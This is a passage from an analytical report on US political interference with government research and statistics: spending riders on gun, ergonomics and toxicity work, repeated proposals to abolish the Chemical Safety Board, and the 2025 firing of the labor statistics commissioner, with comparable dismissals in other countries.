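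The fiscal 1998 version let OSHA work on a standard but not issue one. House negotiators promised that this would be the last such restriction, according to a timeline in *In a flash, Congress kills ergo legislation, ending decade of OSHA action*, but both chambers voted for another rider in 2000. OSHA issued its final standard that November, before the two sides had settled the spending bill, and Congress dropped the rider as pointless. A few months later, Congress voted to revoke the standard, and President George W. Bush signed the measure.

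These riders helped delay a formal proposal from 1995 to 1999, although OSHA had also started over and did not publish one in the year it was free to do so. The delay may have decided the outcome, because President Bill Clinton could have vetoed any attempt to revoke the standard if OSHA had finished it by 1998.

Research on the injuries continued. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research agency separate from OSHA, published a large review in 1997 that found evidence linking them to work. In the fiscal 1999 law, Congress provided $890,000 for the National Academy of Sciences to examine the question again. The House Committee on Education and the Workforce's *Workplace Preservation Act* (1999), a report by the Republican majority, argued that nobody yet knew how much lifting or typing was too much. That was a serious objection to the rule and a sensible reason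 to pay for a study, but it doesn't explain why Congress had earlier stopped OSHA from writing even a guideline.

### Riders for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The main current example is a clause in a fiscal 2027 environmental spending bill before the U.S. Congress. It would forbid the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to "develop, finalize, or issue assessments" under its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a program that assesses how toxic individual chemicals are. Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, chairs the subcommittee responsible for the bill. The full House Appropriations Committee approved it 35 to 27, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act* (2026), but the bill is not yet law.

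House appropriators had proposed a similar ban for fiscal 2026. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main lobby, praised it and criticized the scientific rigor of IRIS. Finishing and Coating's *U.S. House Appropriations Committee Defunds EPA Hex Chrome Assessment Program*, which carried the statement, focused on hexavalent chromium, a substance metal finishers use and IRIS had linked to cancer in a 2024 assessment. The National Academies had already faulted the clarity of IRIS's methods in 2011. But a ban on all assessments would also block better ones, including those whose results are not yet known.

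A second clause in the House's fiscal 2026 bill forbade the EPA to finalize a draft assessment that the clause cited by title, according to PEER, a group that represents environmental whistleblowers. The draft, published in January 2025, covered two PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in sewage sludge that farmers spread as fertilizer. It found risks to human health above the levels the agency considers acceptable. Inside Climate News' *Why Farmers May Be Able to Continue Fertilizing Fields With PFAS-Contaminated Sewage* reported that an industry coalition had met EPA officials to discuss the assessment and the coalition's own possible liability. The meeting does not show who wrote the clause.

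The clause may not be in the final law. CASA's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations*, which summarizes that law for California's wastewater agencies, lists $9 million for research on PFAS in farming but doesn't mention the ban, though those agencies would have had good reason to care about it. Final negotiations remove many riders. The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott's *Democrats Eliminate Dozens of Poison Pill Rider from Defense, Labor-HHS, Transportation-Housing Appropriations* lists a proposal to end gun violence prevention research among those dropped for fiscal 2026.

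Appropriators can also target a study's sponsor. A January 2025 draft from a federal committee on underage drinking linked even low levels of drinking to higher mortality. House appropriators later moved to defund the committee, according to VinePair. A former official told AP they were asked to "kill the study" while in the Trump administration. A distillers' trade group called the research "irretrievably flawed". This sequence looks more like retaliation than the political science clause does, though the defunding was only a House proposal.

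### Why riders last

Committees usually write a spending bill by starting from the previous year's text, so a clause stays in unless a majority is willing to fight over removing it in a bill that has to pass. Stopgap laws generally extend the previous year's conditions along with its funding. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Tiahrt language went into the fiscal 2009 law without public debate.

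The health spending bill for fiscal 2027 before the U.S. Congress repeats the 1996 wording against promoting gun control. It would also extend to 2029 a clause requiring officials to apply breast cancer screening advice from before 2009, when a federal expert panel stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties. The clause has stayed in place even though the panel went back to recommending them, every two years, in 2024.

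Some drafters try to avoid annual renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF)* (2015) found that most of the gun-related riders on ATF's money had wording apparently meant to make them permanent. Since 2008, the Tiahrt Amendment has covered that fiscal year "and thereafter", which GAO interpreted as permanent law. NRA-ILA says the amendment became permanent in 2006. Yet the subcommittee chairman at a May 2026 hearing, described in the House Oversight Committee's *Second Amendment Must be Safeguarded Against Overreach* (2026), spoke of a rider that Congress has to renew every year and promised a standalone law to replace it.

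A rider's survival depends on its supporters and opponents, as well as on Congress copying it from one year's spending bill into the next. The ergonomics clauses had business support, but unions and the White House fought them every year. Gun-rights groups have defended the Tiahrt Amendment for two decades, and its opponents have usually had other priorities.

### Why officials read them broadly

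The Antideficiency Act forbids federal employees to spend money that Congress has not made available. If an agency spends money on something a rider prohibits, GAO generally considers that a violation, because no money is available for that purpose. The agency must report violations to the president and Congress, and it can suspend or dismiss the employee responsible. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000.

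Prosecutions are extremely rare, but officials still risk more by approving a doubtful project, which could lead to an investigation, than by rejecting a lawful one, which at most brings a complaint from a disappointed scientist. Officials can also face pressure without a prosecution. After ATF released protected trace data in response to public records requests, members of Congress asked its director at the 2026 hearing whether anyone had been punished. Nobody had been, and the director called the release a mistake and blamed bad software and a shortage of staff.

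Precise wording makes agencies less cautious. In 1995 the head of OSHA's ergonomics team said that staff would keep working on the standard unless Congress told them "do not work on any ergonomics standards or go to jail". If Congress prohibited only publication, the work could continue. The fiscal 1996 rider also prohibited development. The word "promote" in the Dickey Amendment gave CDC managers no such clear limit.

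### The case for legislative control

Defenders of research riders rightly argue that public money is limited, that no scientist has a right to it, and that peer reviewers cannot decide how much a country should spend on political science rather than physics. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly. Some limits also rest on ethics. For example, *Animal Research Restrictions in House FY 2027 Labor-HHS Appropriation Bill* (Cobb, 2026) describes a House proposal for fiscal 2027 to restrict painful NIH-funded experiments on dogs and cats. Legislators who overreach can still be outvoted, as when the House narrowly rejected Representative Patrick Toomey's 2003 amendment against individual NIH grants.

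This defense is strongest for Coburn's clause, which was crude but concerned what to study next. It is much weaker for the sludge rider, because the EPA had already done most of the research and the rider would have stopped it from finishing. Legislators who distrusted the draft could have paid for an outside review, as Congress did with ergonomics.

Scarce money is also a weak reason for the Tiahrt Amendment, since ATF collects the data anyway. Its supporters have better arguments in privacy and the safety of investigations, but those would allow releasing older records with the names removed. NRA-ILA adds that trace data are biased and cannot represent all crime guns. That warning is fair, but it would be more convincing if researchers could examine the records and try to correct the bias. Voters can hold legislators accountable only for decisions they can see, and it is hard to see a clause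 that passes inside a huge spending bill without a separate vote.

| Rider | What the wording blocks | Breadth | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiahrt Amendment | Release of gun-trace records, with exceptions for law enforcement | One set of records | Since fiscal 2003 | Cities lost evidence for new lawsuits; loss to research unmeasured |
| Political science limit | NSF grants not certified as promoting security or the economy | One discipline | March 2013 to January 2014 | NSF canceled one of two annual grant calls, probably in response |
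| Ergonomics riders | Issuing a standard and, in fiscal 1996, developing one | One regulator's work on one hazard | Fiscal 1995, 1996 and 1998 | Helped delay a proposal until 1999; research continued |
| IRIS ban | New EPA toxicity assessments under the program | One program, all chemicals | Proposed for fiscal 2027 | None yet |

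## Repeated requests to abolish the Chemical Safety Board

Congress wrote the restrictions on gun, ergonomics and toxicity research, but it has protected the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board from the White House. President Donald Trump has asked Congress to stop funding the board in all six budget requests of his two terms. Congress rejected the first five and has not finished work on the sixth. The requests seem to come from a general wish for fewer independent agencies rather than from anything the board found. They have probably still done some harm, mainly because the administration that wanted to close the board was also responsible for choosing its members.

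### What the board does

Congress created the board in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and it began work in January 1998. It investigates accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or cause substantial property damage. Its investigators look for the underlying failures of equipment, maintenance, training or management that allowed an accident. They examine physical evidence, read maintenance records and interview workers and managers. A draft report then goes through internal and outside review before the board's members vote on it.

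Most Chemical Safety Board investigations take six to 18 months. A former investigator told Kaur and Moss (2026), in *US Chemical Safety Board faces steep cuts during probe of Washington paper*, that a major accident can require about 20 investigators. The agency had only about 50 employees at its largest. It has to ignore most of the roughly eight chemical accidents that companies report each month.

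The board cannot issue regulations, citations or fines. It makes recommendations to companies, industry groups, unions and regulators, which can reject them. After a fatal fire at an Ohio refinery in 2022, OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, proposed more than $156,000 in penalties against BP for breaking its rules on hazardous processes. The board instead recommended that refineries adopt policies for managing chemical overflows, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025).

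### The six requests

| Fiscal year | White House request | Result in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | Elimination, in each of the four years | Congress maintained or increased the budget each time |
| 2026 | No operating money; about $844,000 in emergency funds to close the board | $14.0 million enacted |
| 2027 | $0 | House committee approved $14.0 million; final law pending |

The request for fiscal 2026 was unusually explicit. In documents published on May 30, 2025, the White House budget office proposed to eliminate the board permanently by September 30, 2026. The board's own budget submission also requested no funding and argued that its work duplicated that of other agencies. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, concluded that the White House had imposed the submission, as Joselow reported in *White House proposes shutting down chemical safety agency*. Barab was guessing, but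 he was probably right, because within weeks the board's chair, Steve Owens, released a video arguing that the board more than paid for itself by preventing accidents.

House appropriators proposed $8.2 million for the board, a cut of more than 40%. Senate appropriators voted 26 to 2 for a bill that kept its budget at $14.4 million, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. The final law provided $14 million. That was $400,000, or about 3%, less than in the previous two years, according to *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), a client note from the law firm King & Spalding.

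### The Longview disaster

For fiscal 2027, the White House again requested no funding for the board, and the House subcommittee again proposed about $8.2 million in its draft. Mike Simpson of Idaho, the subcommittee's chair, said the wider bill made "fiscally responsible reductions". His office did not answer when Kaur and Moss asked why such a small agency should lose so much.

On May 26, 2026, eight days before the full committee was due to vote, a tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington. The tank held 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic chemical used in papermaking. The accident killed 11 workers and injured eight others. The board's investigators arrived the next day, and the proposed cut became national news.

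On June 3 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview, restoring the board's budget to $14 million. Dake (2026), in *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board’s*, reported that the amendment had support from both parties. Gluesenkamp Perez attributed that support partly to Idaho's close ties to the timber industry, which she said helped people there understand what such accidents do to families.

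The Longview accident clearly changed the House bill, but it may not change the final result. The House had proposed the same $8.2 million a year earlier, and the board still received $14 million, even though no disaster had occurred to build support for it. Senator Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, took credit for stopping that earlier attempt and promised to resist again. The accident probably brought the House to the Senate's position several months early.

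Less than a week after the Longview chemical disaster, the White House Office of Management and Budget still opposed the Chemical Safety Board, telling Oregon Public Broadcasting that the board was redundant and unconstitutional (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*).

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the spending bill that covers the board on November 12, but Congress has not yet passed a full-year law. Both chambers' stopgap bills kept agencies in that bill at fiscal 2026 funding levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The board can therefore continue the Longview investigation for now, but it does not know its budget for the rest of the year.

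### The administration's reasons

The administration's main argument is that the board duplicates other agencies' work. The fiscal 2026 submission said that the EPA and OSHA could already investigate chemical accidents. It objected that the board "generates unprompted studies" of the industry and recommends policies it has no authority to create or enforce. It argued that agencies with the power to regulate should do this work instead, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*.

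The board's work overlaps with OSHA's, since both may send people to the same accident. OSHA mainly checks whether the employer broke a rule, while the board also examines whether the rule was adequate and can address recommendations to OSHA. Merging the board into a regulator would make it easier to turn findings into rules, but it would also leave officials judging the adequacy of rules that their own agency wrote. Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer who advises companies on safety compliance, told Bloomberg Government that employers were not looking to OSHA to replace the board and that OSHA probably couldn't.

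The board's investigations are "unprompted" only in the sense that it chooses which accidents to investigate and doesn't need a request to write a report. But the Clean Air Act requires it to investigate accidental releases, so investigating a fatal explosion is part of its legal duty.

Congress deliberately gave the board no enforcement power. It also made the National Transportation Safety Board, the much larger body that investigates plane crashes, independent but unable to issue fines. Companies may cooperate more readily with investigators who cannot penalize them, although lawsuits and other agencies' investigations still give them reasons to be careful.

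OMB objected that the board is an "unconstitutional independent agency" that violates the president's right to oversee the executive branch. Congress could address that objection without closing the board by letting the president dismiss its members at will. The objection also applies to independent agencies in general, whatever they publish.

OMB has also given broader reasons for abolishing the board: fiscal responsibility and the "proper role of the Federal Government" for fiscal 2026, and a plan to streamline government functions for fiscal 2027. The direct savings would be tiny, at $14 million a year.

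### Is there a finding behind the requests?

The administration's official explanations do not mention a report it disliked, and the timing of the requests does not suggest that one prompted them. The first request came at the start of Trump's first term, and the others followed in ordinary budget rounds. The May 2025 proposal came about a week after the board published a report on three serious incidents, one of them fatal, at a Honeywell plant in Louisiana. That short gap is weak evidence of retaliation, because the White House had been trying to close the board since 2017, and Honeywell responded publicly by stressing that it had improved safety and that the board had no further recommendations for it.

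The requests also don't match the pattern of a cut aimed at specific unwelcome work. The 1996 cut to the CDC's budget removed only the amount spent on its gun research. Trump's requests would end all the board's investigations, including those that might clear a company of blame.

The fiscal 2027 request left no funding for the Chemical Safety Board. In the same spending bill, it also left none for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Native American arts institute or a grant program for cultural groups in Washington, none of which investigates industry. The request would also have cut the EPA by 52%.

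For fiscal 2026, the White House asked for cuts of about 8% at OSHA and 10% at the mine safety regulator, but nearly 80% at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which does research. Along with the request to close the Chemical Safety Board, this suggests that the administration values studying workplace hazards much less than enforcing existing rules. That priority may be a poor one, but it does not depend on what any particular study found.

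The strongest evidence against retaliation is that the industry the board investigates opposed abolishing it. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, said it valued the board's work and wanted it to continue, and lobbied the White House and Congress to keep the board. The Chlorine Institute, which represents companies that make and distribute chlorine, said it was "deeply concerned" about the proposal. By contrast, the National Rifle Association had asked for the cut to the CDC's funding.

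The council praised the proposed ban on the EPA's toxicity assessments, so it does not defend all federal research on principle. Its members have reasons to treat those assessments differently from the board's accident reports. A toxicity assessment can lead to limits on a product that many companies sell, while an accident report usually concerns one plant, and competitors can use it to avoid the same accident. The council was also careful not to offend President Trump, saying that it appreciated his efforts to use taxpayers' money wisely.

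Some doubt remains because the fiscal 2026 submission included objections to the board's policy recommendations. An administration that wants less regulation might have treated a board that regularly called for fewer rules more favorably. If so, the requests would partly be retaliation for what the board was expected to recommend. But the administration tried to close so many other bodies that it probably would have wanted to close this one anyway, and no known document or lobbying campaign ties the requests to the board's conclusions.

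### The harm done by requests that fail

Congress can refuse to abolish the board, but it cannot make the president nominate members. The law provides for five members, whom the president appoints to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. The Trump administration appointed only one new member during his first term. After Vanessa Sutherland resigned in June 2018, the board had three members and no permanent chair, and all three terms were due to end by August 2020, according to Safety+Health's *EPA OIG report pinpoints CSB’s top management challenges*.

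Safety+Health's *EPA OIG report examines short-staffed Chemical Safety Board’s management challenges* reported that a shortage of investigators in 2020 had forced the board to pause two cases. The board was trying to hire at least 10 more people. It developed a backlog of unfinished investigations, some dating back to 2016. The board announced that it had cleared the backlog in December 2023, nearly three years after Trump left office.

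By then President Joe Biden had filled three seats, Congress had raised the budget to $14.4 million, and the White House had stopped asking for the board's closure. Because these changes happened in the same period, it is hard to say which mattered most.

The board has vacancies again. Catherine Sandoval left in July 2025, leaving Owens and Sylvia Johnson, both Biden nominees, as the only members. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* said this left the board without a quorum, but that appears to be wrong. The board's regulations require three members for a quorum only when it has at least three. Two members can still act, but only if they agree.

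The more serious risk is that the board loses one of its two members. The EPA Office of Inspector General, which oversees the board, explained in *The CSB’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) that a single member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. Johnson began a five-year term in February 2022, so Owens could be alone from early 2027 unless Johnson stays on or someone else joins. The board may be close to finishing its work on Longview by then, and investigators could complete their report with nobody authorized to approve it.

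### The board's own failings

The requests cannot explain all of the board's problems. It has not had a full five members since 2011, six years before the first request. In September 2022 the inspector general found that leadership disputes, as well as unfilled posts, had hampered its work. Rolfsen (2022) summarized the inspector general's recommendations in *Chemical Safety Investigations Impeded by Staffing, Leadership*. They were mostly about ordinary management, such as filling jobs faster, planning handovers when people left and updating the procedures for writing and reviewing reports. Owens and Johnson accepted that there was "much work to be done". The inspector general later also listed ethical conduct among the board's main challenges.

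It is difficult to say how much each of these causes contributed to the backlog. The administration could still be partly to blame for the oldest cases, which began before Trump took office. Investigations normally take up to 18 months, so a case from 2016 would usually have become late in 2017 or 2018, after the requests had started. The White House is responsible for leaving seats empty, because only the president can nominate members. The board's leaders bear more of the responsibility for poor handovers and internal disputes, though a full board and a permanent chair would have made those problems easier to fix.

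It is less clear how much the requests themselves drove staff away. Experienced engineers might avoid an agency that the president wants to close within 18 months, and current staff might look for more secure jobs. The inspector general had listed staff vacancies and attrition as a major challenge for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the threat of closure were enough to empty the agency, vacancies and attrition should have worsened after the requests resumed in 2025.

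The threat of abolition does not seem to have driven many staff to leave the board. For its fiscal 2026 report, the inspector general surveyed the board's staff and sent the board a questionnaire about staffing, then named only two major challenges, the incomplete board and weak information security. The report did note that the chief information officer's post had been vacant since June 2025, just after the White House proposed closing the board. One vacancy is weak evidence, and departures could still increase. For now, the empty board seats are much better evidence of harm than any loss of staff.

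The requests also affect what the board's supporters can ask for. When the request is zero, supporters have to spend their effort on keeping last year's budget, and an $8.2 million offer can seem like a compromise. The American Society of Safety Professionals campaigned for the board throughout the fiscal 2026 debate and announced the result in *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). The "full" amount was $400,000 less than the year before, and the budget had already been flat for three years while prices rose.

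## The firing of the US labor statistics chief after the 2025 jobs report

On August 1, 2025, hours after the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published weak job figures, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her of rigging them. The BLS is the Labor Department agency that measures employment and inflation. Trump could remove her without anyone's consent, whereas closing the Chemical Safety Board required Congress, which refused. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) points out that his administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. The case for calling the firing retaliation is unusually strong because Trump announced his reason himself.

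### How the bureau estimates jobs

Each month the bureau surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, asking how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025). Decker (2026) estimates in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that these employers account for roughly a quarter of US payroll jobs.

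The bureau then uses this sample to estimate employment for the whole country. Within each narrow industry, it calculates how fast combined employment grew at the employers that answered both this month and last month. It applies that growth rate to last month's total for the industry. This method misses new businesses, which cannot enter the sample until at least a year after they first hire someone, and closed ones, which don't answer surveys. The bureau uses a statistical model to estimate the jobs these businesses add and remove. Finally, it adjusts for regular seasonal changes, such as ski resorts opening for the winter.

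The bureau usually publishes its first estimate on the first Friday of the next month, after collecting answers for only 10 to 16 days. Many employers reply late, so the bureau revises each figure twice and later checks it against tax records.

| Estimate | When it appears | Participating employers that have answered (2024 average) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early the next month | 60.4% |
| Second | One month later | 89.0% |
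| Third | Two months later | 90.9% |
| Annual benchmark | The February after the March it measures | Nearly all employers, from unemployment insurance records |

These revisions can look alarming because the headline number is a small difference between two very large ones. The first estimate for June 2025 was a gain of 147,000 jobs, and the second was 14,000. If about two-thirds of the answers behind the second estimate had arrived in time for the first, as in 2024, those early answers would represent about 108 million jobs and, leaving aside the other adjustments, a gain of 100,000. The late answers would represent about 51 million jobs, and a loss of only 86,000 of those, or one job in 600, would bring the national gain down to 14,000.

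The revision for May, from 144,000 to 19,000, is more surprising because it came between the second and third estimates, when few new survey responses normally arrive, although employers can still correct earlier ones. The Journalist's Resource found that the bureau had not cut a reported monthly gain by more than half since 2007. Government employers often report late, and the Congressional Research Service attributed nearly half of the revisions for the two months to government jobs, largely in education.

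Together the revisions lowered estimated national employment by 258,000 jobs, or about 0.16%. Bloom and colleagues ranked this 28th in size among 482 releases since 1985, so a revision at least that large has come about once in every 17 reports.

### The accusation

*The Employment Situation* (2025), released by the Bureau of Labor Statistics on August 1, put July's gain at 73,000 jobs. The survey cannot reliably distinguish a monthly change of less than about 136,000 from zero, so the bureau wrote that employment had "changed little". It also called the revisions for May and June "larger than normal".

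That afternoon Trump posted that the figures were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". He ordered McEntarfer's dismissal, and Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer announced that the deputy commissioner, William Wiatrowski, would run the bureau, as Rugaber (2025) reported in *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report*. McEntarfer, a labor economist nominated by President Joe Biden, had taken office in January 2024 after the Senate confirmed her 86–8. The senators who voted for her included JD Vance, now Trump's vice president.

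Trump also accused McEntarfer of faking job numbers to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election. He cited overstatements of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs. The bureau itself had publicly corrected the first in August 2024 and the second on November 1, four days before the election. An official trying to help Harris would probably not have published those corrections before the vote.

The charge also rests on a mistaken view of the commissioner's job. The commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee, and career staff collect the survey answers, calculate the estimates and write up the results. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, said after the firing that commissioners do not see the numbers until staff have finished them. To fake a jobs figure, McEntarfer would have needed help from career staff, any of whom could have exposed her, and the tax records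 would later have contradicted the result.

Trump had a better case that the bureau's estimates had become less accurate. The share of selected employers that supplied data for the survey fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024. Decker found that the annual correction for March 2025, which lowered estimated private employment, was the largest since 2009 as a share of jobs. The model for new and closed businesses caused only 14% of that error, which suggests that the survey itself is getting worse. Even so, the annual corrections since the mid-2000s have never reached 1% of private employment and have usually been smaller than the revisions to gross domestic product.

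The bureau also had management failures. In 2024 it released some inflation and employment data at the wrong times. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general found the bureau still needed more safeguards. A president could reasonably have replaced McEntarfer over such problems, but Trump kept her for more than six months and fired her on the day of a weak jobs report, when no decision about her job was due.

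Trump's treatment of earlier revisions also counts against an innocent explanation. Econbrowser (2025), an economics blog, listed six previous commissioners who oversaw two-month revisions that were comparably large relative to total employment. One was Beach, whom Trump did not fire. The comparison is a little unfair, since the pandemic gave Beach an obvious excuse. Still, it is very hard to believe that Trump would have dismissed McEntarfer if the bureau had discovered 258,000 extra jobs.

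### The bureau since the firing

Wiatrowski, a longtime career official, led the bureau for a year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had criticized the bureau and suggested publishing job figures quarterly instead of monthly. The White House withdrew the nomination after several important Republican senators refused to meet Antoni, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026).

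In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had worked at the bureau since 2015. The Senate confirmed him on August 7 by 51 votes to 47, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). Senators voted on dozens of nominees at once, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of how they viewed him. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner and one of the economists who worked with Bloom, welcomed the choice of an insider with no record of political writing. Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance.

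The firing did not lead to a budget cut. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives the requests, appropriations and staffing below, and COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives the House figure.

| Fiscal year | White House request | Final law | Staff (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $712.8 million | $704.0 million | 2,019 |
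| 2026 | $648.0 million | $708.5 million | 1,773 |
| 2027 | $668.0 million | Pending; House committee approved $716.5 million | 1,754 planned |

The White House asked for the fiscal 2026 cut in spring 2025, before the disputed report, so the request cannot have been a response to it. Congress also kept the bureau in the Labor Department, although the administration wants to merge it with two other statistical agencies in the Commerce Department.

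Staff losses have damaged the bureau more than its budget has. By February 2026, 13 of its 35 leadership posts were vacant, and economists with doctorates were doing fieldwork. The firing probably explains few of the departures, because the administration was already offering buyouts and early retirement across the government and had frozen hiring before it fired McEntarfer. Fear of further dismissals may still have encouraged some people to leave.

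In 2025, the bureau also shrank its consumer price sample and dropped about 350 producer price indexes because it lacked resources. The 43-day government shutdown that autumn prevented it from measuring October's unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history.

The shutdown also provided a small test of the usual explanation for revisions, which is that late survey answers cause most of the large ones. Employers had extra time to answer the September survey, and 80.2% did so before the first estimate, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The bureau then revised September's job growth by only 11,000. This is consistent with the explanation, though one month is weak evidence.

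The bureau's one notable change of method came in February 2026, when its model for new and closed businesses began using the current month's survey results as well as past trends. Decker noted that staff had used this approach temporarily in 2020 and 2021, and again for data published in early 2025, when it made later corrections smaller. The approach may exaggerate random monthly swings, but its earlier use makes it look like a technical improvement, and nothing suggests that Trump asked for it.

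There is no evidence that anyone has altered the published numbers, before the firing or since. Under Wiatrowski the bureau reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation. On the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since those of August 2025, and Matsumoto took office four days later. Officials changing figures to please the president would probably have changed these first. The tax records offer a further check, and the next full correction, for March 2026, is due in February 2027.

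### What the firing cost in trust

Stock indexes fell about 1.5% on August 1, but investors were already reacting to the jobs report when Trump fired McEntarfer that afternoon. Bloom and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the firing with an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. The index averaged 251 in the week before the firing and 378 in the week after.

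They then removed the parts of the rise that had other likely causes. They subtracted about 8 points for the employment revisions, based on how the index had moved after earlier revisions. Of the 253 articles that mentioned uncertainty that week, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so they attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise to the firing. This put the firing's effect at 22 points, an increase of 9%. A looser method, which compared coverage of McEntarfer only with coverage of a Federal Reserve governor who resigned the same day, gave 83 points.

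The economists then used earlier estimates of how uncertainty affects the economy to calculate that a 22-point rise lasting one week would mean about $19 billion in lost output and 31,000 fewer jobs. Since the bureau's annual budget was about $704 million, they concluded that trust in official statistics is worth roughly $25 for every dollar spent on them.

This study is a useful attempt to put a dollar figure on something nobody can observe directly, but the figure deserves little confidence. The index measures newspaper coverage, and the firing was front-page news whether or not any company changed its plans. Trump had also announced new tariffs on dozens of countries the evening before. The calculation assumes that the whole economy responds to uncertainty as strongly as industrial production does, although factories usually react more than services. Groshen's former job and McEntarfer's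 comments on the paper are further reasons for caution. The study supports the modest conclusion that the firing increased public worry about economic policy. It did not measure whether people still trusted the bureau's data.

### When a president can remove an agency's head

McEntarfer had no legal protection against the dismissal. The statute gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and does not require the president to show a good reason.

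Congress has given some other officials stronger protection. The president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. Trump removed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, anyway. On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6 to 3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned the 1935 decision, according to the National Constitution Center. In a separate case that day, it did not let Trump remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

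The ruling did not affect the labor statistics chief, who already had no protection from removal, but it makes new protection harder to design. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concluded that the decision probably covers commissions that exercise executive power, for example by suing in federal court or issuing binding rules. A statistical agency does neither, so Congress could argue that it may still protect a chief statistician, but courts might reject that argument. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

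The same doubt applies to the Chemical Safety Board, whose members have the protection that FTC commissioners lost. The board cannot fine companies or set safety standards, but it has issued a binding rule that requires companies to report accidents. If the courts extend the ruling to such bodies, a president who cannot persuade Congress to close the board could dismiss its members instead.

### Other officials dismissed over findings

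In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, removed Mike Collins and Maria Langan-Riekhof, who led the council that writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. The council had concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted the claim Trump had used to justify deporting alleged members under a wartime law. Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicization of intelligence. But her chief of staff had earlier asked for changes to the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president, which makes retaliation the likelier motive.

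The evidence of retaliation is weaker in the case of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency that August. Two months earlier, a preliminary assessment by the agency had found that US strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while Trump insisted they had obliterated it. But Hegseth removed other senior officers around the same time and had been replacing military leaders all year.

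A 2019 case in Brazil closely resembles McEntarfer's. Satellite alerts from the national space institute, INPE, showed a steep rise in the clearing of the Amazon forest. President Jair Bolsonaro called the data false and suggested that the institute's director, Ricardo Galvão, was working for an environmental group. Galvão publicly called the president's behavior cowardly and lost his job in early August. The government could cite that insult as grounds for dismissal, but it came after Bolsonaro's attack on the data. Removing Galvão did not change the institute's findings. In November, its more precise annual survey showed that deforestation had risen by about 30%, to its highest level in more than a decade. In 2021, however, the government released the annual figure only after that year's UN climate summit, although the institute's report was dated before the summit.

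David Nutt's dismissal in Britain is a less clear example. Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council that advises ministers on illegal drugs. In October 2009 a research center published a lecture in which he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticized the government's decision to toughen the law on cannabis. Home Secretary Alan Johnson dismissed him, saying that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy.

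Johnson's distinction is reasonable in principle, because a minister needs advisers who can lose an argument without continuing it in public. But much of the lecture compared harms, the subject on which the government had sought Nutt's advice, and Johnson would probably have tolerated an adviser who publicly defended the policy. Several members of the council resigned in protest, and Nutt founded an independent committee to continue the research. The government later published principles on how ministers should treat scientific advisers.

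### Why a dismissal can be more useful than a cut

One advantage of firing an official over cutting an agency's funding is speed. Trump removed McEntarfer in an afternoon, whereas Congress took almost three years after Kellermann's 1993 study to cut the CDC's money for firearm research, and the NRA had to win over a committee first.

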